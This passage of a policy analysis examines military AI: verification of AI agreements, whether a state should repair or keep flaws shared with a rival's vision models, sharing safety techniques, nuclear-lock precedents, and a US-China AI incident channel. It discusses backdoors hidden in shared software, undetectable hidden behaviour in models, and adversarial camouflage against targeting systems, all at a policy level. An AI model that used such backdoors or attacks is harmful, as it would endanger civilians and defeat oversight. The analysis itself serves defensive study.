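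Let S be 20, G be 60 and k be 2. If secret arming has a 20 percent chance of success per period, monitoring must catch at least 38 percent of attempts. If the chance is 30 percent, monitoring must catch at least 71 percent. An agreement about something a state can build or change quickly therefore needs much closer inspection, which usually exposes more secrets.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three historical cases. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s even though it had no continuing weapons programme after 1996. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the CIA was using inspection visits to contact people plotting against him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections partly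 because they would reveal how few weapons it had in stock.

The third case is more encouraging. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987 after narrowing inspectors' access. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without learning the design of permitted ones.

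The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the rivalries, not how much arming better inspections could have prevented. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead adversaries to take a calculated risk on intensive verification, so the conflict between the two requirements doesn't determine the outcome in every case.

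How severe this conflict would be for AI depends on what an agreement limits. A cap on the size of data centres would be among the easier rules to check, because large buildings and their cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. An inspector who went inside to count chips would learn something about the building's layout, but might not need to see any software.

A rule about which models a country may train is harder to verify, because inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the secrets at stake, including model weights, algorithms and users' data, and recommends methods that check compliance without disclosing them. Ideally, a device like the missile sensor would report only whether a program breaks the rule. These methods are at an early stage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*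 (2025) suggests that governments could already take the simpler precaution of building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

Rules about how a targeting model behaves would probably be the hardest to verify. Suppose two countries agree that their models must never classify marked ambulances as targets. To check this, an inspector has to show the model pictures and see its answers, which is also how a black-box attacker looks for weaknesses. The owner could limit the inspector to a few hundred pictures and have a neutral body report only whether the model passed. But an army can replace the software within hours after the inspector leaves, and a neutral body may contain spies, as the inspection teams in Iraq did.

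AI also casts doubt on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that inspectors with enough access can always detect cheating. In their model, only the danger to security therefore prevents a deal. A search of every building in Iraq would eventually have shown whether there were weapons. But inspectors with every weight in a large language model might still not know whether it contained hidden behaviour, since the TrojAI teams had no reliable way to find out.

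### Repairing a flaw or keeping it for attack

A state faces a more awkward choice when it finds a weakness that its own models share with a rival's. Suppose countries A and B have adapted the same open vision model, and A's engineers discover that it overlooks launchers parked beside solar panels. If A repairs its own model, B may notice and do the same. If A leaves its model unrepaired so that it can exploit the flaw in B's during a war, B may find the flaw first.

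Let G be what A would gain by exploiting B's flaw in a war, and L what A would lose if B exploited A's. Let d be the chance that B finds the flaw by itself before the war, and w the chance that A's repair gives it away. Assume that if B learns of the flaw, it repairs its own model and attacks A's if A's is still vulnerable. A can then expect

keeping the flaw: (1 − d)·G − d·L

repairing its own model: (1 − d)(1 − w)·G

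The table sets G at 100 and leaves out the cost of the repair.

| Situation | d | w | L | Keeping | Repairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal stakes | 20% | 30% | 100 | 60 | 56 |
| A depends more on its AI than B does | 20% | 30% | 200 | 40 | 56 |
| A can repair more quietly | 20% | 10% | 100 | 60 | 72 |
| B is more likely to find the flaw | 40% | 30% | 100 | 20 | 42 |

If the stakes are equal, A does slightly better by keeping the flaw. Repairing it is better if A has more to lose, can work more quietly or faces a more capable rival. The United States probably relies more than most countries on AI for targeting, so it has more reason to repair flaws.

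Data on flaws in ordinary software give a rough estimate of d. In RAND's study of secret software flaws, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, outsiders found about 5.7 percent of the flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that at least two parties independently discovered 15 to 20 percent of the flaws in its data within a year. Over five years, an annual rate of 5.7 percent would give outsiders about a 25 percent chance of finding a given flaw, and a rate of 15 percent would give them about a 56 percent chance. If the stakes are equal and d is 56 percent, A should repair the flaw even if the repair is certain to alert B. However, these rates count discovery by any outsider, not just by B.

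Governments have faced this choice about software for years. When an American agency finds a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret, under rules the White House published in 2017. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how useful it is for spying or military operations. In 2015 the NSA claimed to have disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure does not measure how dangerous the other 9 percent were, or how long the agency had used the disclosed flaws before reporting them.

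The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years. After someone stole the tool, Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry program used it to attack more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The agency had to consider theft as well as independent discovery, and theft raises d in the formula above. China goes further in collecting flaws. Since 2021 it has required makers of software and network products to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, which could let its intelligence services see them early.

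AI models differ from Windows in two ways that affect the decision. A software maker has to send a fix to every customer, so attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. An army can retrain a model on a closed network without telling anyone, so w may be low. But retraining is less certain to remove the flaw than correcting a few lines of code. A may therefore have to test the model in the field, where B's satellites could photograph rows of launchers parked beside solar panels.

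If A reported the flaw publicly, neither side could exploit it, and the result would be zero on the table's scale. A would rarely do this for purely military reasons. It might do it to protect civilians who use the same open model, or because it wanted B's model to work properly, for example if the flaw caused B to mistake school buses for launchers.

### What to tell allies

An ally that uses the same model has the same flaw. If A keeps the flaw secret to use in attacks and doesn't warn the ally, L must also include the ally's losses. If A warns the ally, more people know the secret. Suppose each informed country has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 8 percent with four allies and about 18 percent with ten.

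Armed forces already deal with similar problems. E.J. Herold, a former NATO official who joined Long on the podcast, recalled that the American command in Afghanistan had to decide whether to warn an allied patrol about a roadside bomb when the warning might expose an intelligence source. General Stanley McChrystal changed the principle there from a "need to know" to a "need to share". Withholding information also makes joint planning harder. Long described how a few trusted allies might plan an operation and hand the finished plan to the others. If the others use AI with a flaw they haven't heard about, they can't judge when to distrust it.

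General advice on defence is much easier to share. On 22 May 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which concerns the data used to train and run AI. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), it highlights three risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and drift, which is a gradual change in the data a system receives. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the intended readers include defence companies and owners of national security systems.

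The agencies allowed unrestricted distribution of the guidance, so Chinese and Russian engineers can read it too. The agencies evidently thought this was worth it, since thousands of suppliers need the advice and secret guidance would never reach most of them. A rival can learn from the guidance how to protect its own data, but not whether any particular American system follows it.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way to sort more sensitive material. The paper concerns government institutes that test advanced civilian AI, but much of it also applies to armed forces. Thurnherr would share testing standards, definitions of an AI incident and general testing software by default, but would decide case by case on detailed testing methods, because they can show how to bring out dangerous abilities. Thurnherr would keep model weights, test results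 from unreleased models and detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies out of a large international network, though a government might give some of them to a single trusted ally.

A test result can help a rival even if it doesn't describe how the model works, because it may point the rival to a line of research it had considered unpromising. Thurnherr also notes that research to make AI safer tends to make it more reliable, so work that protects people is hard to separate from work that improves a system's performance. For example, an army that gives an ally a better way to detect poisoned images also gives it a better targeting system.

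### Secrecy as a defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes. A targeting model's weights are the closest thing it has to a key, but replacing them means retraining the model, and an attack that worked on the stolen weights may also work on the new ones.

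Secrecy is still valuable for AI because it keeps attackers from getting a model's weights and saboteurs from learning whether their sabotage worked. Few known defences against adversarial examples are strong enough for an army to rely on once the enemy has the model.

The case against concealment is that armies overestimate how long secrets last and overlook how secrecy harms their own side. Drones fall behind enemy lines, suppliers suffer break-ins, and people like Walker sell what they know. Fewer experts can look for flaws in a secret model. Holmes adds that a secret weapon may perform badly because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long quote an American wargamer who called secret systems that players must trust to work "magic pixie dust". A commander who has to take a detection model on trust won't know when to overrule it.

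An army can keep a model's weights secret and still test the model as if the enemy had them. If the model fails badly in those tests, the army knows that it is relying on secrecy for protection. It can then limit what it uses the model for and prepare a replacement to use if the weights leak.

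## Sharing safety techniques with a rival

Keeping its own models secret does not protect a government from its rival's mistakes. A Chinese system could mistake an American airliner for a bomber however well the Pentagon had protected its model weights. The United States might therefore want China's software to recognise airliners better, and might even know how to improve it.

Imbrie and Kania warned that sharing safety techniques with a rival, though it could prevent accidents and miscalculation, could also let the rival field reliable military AI sooner. How much sooner depends on how much doubts about reliability hold each country back, a question they left for later research.

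### When safer systems cause more accidents

Suppose a rival has 100 armed drones, each with a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in any year, so it can expect 2 accidents a year. A shared technique halves the chance to 1 percent. Because the drones now seem dependable, the rival fields 300 of them and can expect 3 accidents a year. The technique has worked as promised, but expected accidents have risen by half. They would have fallen only if the rival had kept its fleet below 200.

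More generally, let a be the accident rate and N the number of systems, and suppose that N = k·a^(−ε), where k is a constant. Then

expected accidents = N·a = k·a^(1−ε)

Here ε measures how strongly the rival responds to better reliability. If ε is 0, the rival fields the same number of systems whatever the accident rate, so halving the rate halves the accidents. If ε is above 1, making the system safer increases the total number of accidents. In the example, ε is about 1.6.

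No public data give a value of ε for military AI. It would be low for a country short of money or factories, or for one at war that will use whatever it has. It would be high for an army whose officers hold back because they don't trust the software. Complaints in Chinese military journals about weak testing and untrustworthy models suggest that reliability may be part of what limits China's military AI, though budgets and chips limit it too.

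The example also assumes that the rival would have stayed at 100 drones without help. If it would instead have fielded 300 after two years, still with a 2 percent accident rate, then withholding the technique would lead to 2 accidents a year for two years and 6 a year afterwards. Sharing it would lead to 3 a year from the start. Sharing therefore causes more accidents at first, but the cumulative total is lower after about two years and eight months. A government that expects its rival to deploy regardless has a much stronger case for helping.

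Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues studied a similar danger in a formal model of a technology race. In the model, competitors divide their effort between safety and performance, and higher performance makes a system harder to keep safe. Better safety knowledge makes any given level of performance less dangerous, but competitors may respond by pushing performance further, which under some conditions raises the total risk.

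A safety exchange can also reveal how advanced each side is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager, 2023) examines the effect of such information. In its model, each state again gives up safety to gain performance, and a disaster harms everyone. The researchers compare races in which nobody knows anyone's capabilities, each state knows only its own, or all capabilities are public. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. They also find that revealing capabilities leads states to take fewer risks if they turn out to be far apart and more if they turn out to be close.

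Suppose a state that is unsure of its rival's progress accepts a 5 percent chance of disaster. It would accept 10 percent if it knew the rival was equally advanced, and 2 percent if it knew the rival was far behind. If these two cases are equally likely, openness about progress raises the average risk to 6 percent. But if the state would accept only 7 percent against an equally advanced rival, openness lowers the average to 4.5 percent. Two governments can't be sure before they talk whether openness will raise or lower the risk.

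These models leave out sabotage. The competitors in them want to win and to avoid a disaster, but they don't collect flaws in each other's systems to use in a war.

### Repairing what you hope to exploit

A technique that prevents accidents often blocks attacks too. Suppose country A has a method that lets a vision model detect images unlike anything in its training data and flag them for human review. If A shares this method with country B, B's model will stop labelling school buses in fog as missile launchers. It may also flag A's launchers, because the pattern A painted on them to fool the model is unusual too.

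Let H be what A gains from having fewer accidents on B's side, and q the chance of war. Let R be what B's more reliable weapons would cost A in that war, and E the wartime value of the attacks that the technique would stop. Then

value of sharing to A = H − q·(R + E)

If H is 30, R is 40 and E is 60, A should share only if the chance of war is below 30 percent. If A had no plans to attack B's models, E would be zero and A should share at any chance below 75 percent. Between 30 and 75 percent, A withholds the technique because it wants to keep its attacks for a war, even though sharing would make both countries safer in peacetime. A crisis raises q, the chance of war, so A becomes less willing to share when an accident on B's side could do the most harm, unless A's fear of that accident raises H enough to compensate.

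A may also attend safety talks to find more weaknesses in B's systems. If B's engineers repeatedly ask how A tests infrared cameras at dusk, A's intelligence officers can reasonably suspect that B's cameras have trouble in that light. A would learn much more from joint testing, because it might give A's staff direct access to B's models.

B also has reason to be wary of the offer. A might share the technique because it already knows how to defeat systems that use it, or might hide a backdoor in the software. B can reduce the risk of a backdoor by accepting only a written description and building its own version. It can't easily rule out that A knows how to defeat the technique, and if B refuses the offer, A could take that as indifference to safety.

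### The nuclear precedent

Governments have shared safety technology with enemies before. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries wanted to prevent an unauthorised launch, and early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapon.

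*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding's history of transfers of nuclear safety and security technology, argues that sharing complex techniques takes much closer contact than sharing simple ones. A visiting expert could explain the idea behind an early nuclear weapon lock in an afternoon. Later locks sat deep inside the warhead, so a useful explanation would have given away part of the warhead's design. Complex techniques also depend on know-how that people acquire by working together, which requires long contact and some trust between the scientists.

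American and Russian laboratories worked together in the 1990s to secure Russian warheads and nuclear material. Some of their scientists already knew each other from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country measured one of the other's nuclear tests.

Contact with China didn't last as long. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear science, power and security and was "eager to learn". The United States declined to share its nuclear weapon locks with China in the 1990s. A programme between the two countries' laboratories ended late in the decade amid American accusations that China had stolen weapon designs, which China denied. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing, but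 NTI (2026), an American non-profit group, says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still meet unofficially, most recently at the centre in July 2026.

The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan, a partner of the United States, protect its nuclear weapons, but had not given it locks for them. American officials feared that sharing them would reveal how their own weapons worked, and Pakistan feared that the Americans would hide an off switch in the locks. Chinese regulators raised a similar fear about Nvidia's chips in 2025.

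RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the Soviet case that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. It also suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical work with China and discuss incident reporting and risk management instead. These suggestions conflict, because experts who discuss only those topics may never build the trust needed for harder exchanges.

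The lock is also an unusually favourable precedent because it makes a warhead harder to misuse without making it more destructive. In contrast, a model that mistakes fewer buses for launchers is also better at finding launchers. Even the lock could encourage a country to deploy more weapons, since a government that trusts its locks may be willing to station warheads closer to the front.

The nearest equivalent in AI might be a failsafe, one of the ideas that CSET suggests American, Chinese and Russian experts could explore. A country could show its rival how to make a drone return home when it loses contact with its operator. But if the rival built the drone exactly as described, the first country would know that jamming the radio sends it home. The countries would do better to share only the principle and each choose its own trigger in secret, just as the Soviet Union could use an American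 idea for a lock and set its own codes.

### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals might cooperate. Verification covers methods for checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures, including what counts as an incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and research software. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safe it is.

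They consider whether the work could advance AI worldwide, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. The table combines the first two risks.

| Area | Could it improve a rival's AI? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a partner do harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Rarely, if it only confirms what both sides already know | Yes, about chips and data-centre security | Yes, by hiding a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
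| Protocols | Very little | Little, if the subject isn't sensitive | Not directly, though countries may push standards that suit them |
| Infrastructure | Possibly, because general tools have many uses | Sometimes, if it builds on national systems | Yes, through backdoors or misuse of shared computers |
| Evaluations | Yes, if they include ways to draw out a model's best performance | Yes for cyberattacks, much less for bias | Yes, if joint tests give access to models |

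They judge verification and protocols easier than the other two, but don't rule out any of the four. They suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to look for flaws, so that a hidden backdoor is more likely to be found.

Sharing evaluation methods can help a rival get more out of its own models, because testers need techniques that improve a model's performance to learn the most it can do. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks.

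The ranking covers AI safety research in general, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't try to measure the benefits. The ranking may not hold for targeting models, which are hard to inspect without exposing their weaknesses.

Some of what a government might withhold is already public. Researchers in the United States and China work together more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the Americans' largest partner in AI safety papers. A government loses very little by describing a published technique to a rival, though it could lose a lot by explaining which published techniques had failed on its own systems.

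### What a military could hand over

Military exchanges could cover items more specific than these research areas. The table sorts five of them, starting with those that expose the least.

| Item | Benefit to both sides | What the rival learns | Sensible terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test vocabulary | Each side understands the other's promises and warnings | Almost nothing | Share openly |
| Incident notices | A malfunction looks less like an attack | That a system failed, and roughly when | Send quickly, leaving out the technical cause |
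| Test methods | Each army finds dangerous faults before fielding a system | What the sender looks for, and perhaps what it overlooks | Share the general method and keep the test images |
| Failure data | The same accident is less likely to happen twice | When the sender's model fails | Keep secret until the sender has fixed the fault |
| Robustness techniques | Fewer wrong targets | How to make its weapons more reliable and block some attacks | Share case by case |

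Without a shared vocabulary, two armies can each claim a 1 percent error rate and mean very different things. One may count every mistake its model makes, and the other only those that its analysts failed to catch. If the second army's analysts catch nine mistakes in ten, its model makes mistakes ten times as often as the first army's.

A state that shares a test method can easily reveal failure data as well. State A can tell state B to add fog to 1,000 images and measure how far its model's accuracy falls. If A adds that its own model dropped from 90 to 40 percent, B learns that A is vulnerable to an attack in fog. That result adds little to the safety benefit B gets from the method, but it provides nearly all the military advantage.

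Repairing a fault doesn't always make the old failure data safe to share, because A's allies may still use older versions of the software against B. But a fault that has already caused a public accident is no longer much of a secret, and explaining it could prevent a similar accident on the other side.

Robustness techniques are the hardest to judge because sharing them brings the largest benefit but also gives away the most military advantage. A government would have most reason to share a technique that protects something neither side wants to hit, such as a better way to recognise hospital ships, and least reason to share a general defence against camouflage.

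### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, in Woodside, California. Officials met again in Geneva in May 2024. According to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

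That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

In Manhattan on 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials a system of alerts for AI incidents. The proposal left out chip controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Omitting them removed the subject that had dominated the Geneva meeting, but Beijing also seemed to care about that subject most.

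Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their summit that week. Their governments' announcements, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents. Washington called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called it AI.

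In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Testing is in one of the harder areas on Bucknall and colleagues' list. Comparing how long each side tests a model and who can delay its release would give little away, but comparing ways to draw out its most dangerous abilities would reveal more.

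Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it quotes no military commitment.

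Even Bessent's version of the agreement leaves open which military operations count as "major" and what counts as human involvement in a decision. An officer who checks every target is involved, but so is a general who approves a plan in the morning and lets software choose 1,000 targets by evening. The Pentagon and the PLA could both keep the promise while using AI in very different ways, so they would need to agree on what its terms mean before either could accuse the other of breaking it.

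News reports of the Shenzhen meeting concentrate on the presidents and describe no exchange between technical experts. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions a pledge in the Chinese readout to cooperate more on AI, but no major breakthrough. The two governments have publicly planned to exchange warnings and general practices. They have announced no transfer of failure data, robustness techniques, or information about flaws that each may be keeping secret to use in a war.

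### Why each side is suspicious

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". This is an American's description of Chinese thinking, but Beijing has concrete grounds for suspicion. Bucknall and colleagues note that Washington designed its chip controls explicitly to protect an American advantage in AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert quoted by Global Times, said the United States needed to deal with the problems it had introduced. A Chinese official who hears that American laboratories must stay ahead may reasonably wonder why Washington wants to discuss how China tests its models.

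American officials also have concrete reasons for caution. Their security agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on a huge scale, which China denies. Bessent says that hackers are using dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks, and he calls the American lead the best defence against them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Even modest help could therefore matter. McGuire thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship can support. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

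Both governments could resolve most of these worries by exchanging less technical detail. An alert that a system has malfunctioned doesn't slow China's research or show China how to build a better model.

### What an alert would need to contain

The channel still lacked basic rules in the autumn. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the September announcement, found no start date and no definition of the incidents that would justify using the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

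Experts told VOA what kinds of AI incidents the two governments might warn each other about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger an alert. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, so that it had warnings to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that anything affecting nuclear command should reach the leaders quickly.

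None of them described how the channel would handle a military mistake like the near-boarding of the Chinese ship. A useful message in that case could have contained just three facts: an AI tool produced a false report about the ship, commanders have cancelled the boarding, and no other unit has orders to act on the report. Beijing would not need to know which chatbot was used or what the analyst asked it.

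But Beijing would need a reason to believe the message. Suppose half of the suspicious incidents it sees are accidents and half are deliberate American acts. The United States reports 80 percent of its accidents through the channel, and falsely reports 20 percent of its deliberate acts as accidents. A message then raises the chance that an incident was an accident from 50 to 80 percent. If the United States called every deliberate act an accident, a message would lower that chance to 44 percent, and Beijing would do better to ignore the channel. A state that secretly sabotages its rival's AI will be tempted to report the sabotage as an accident.
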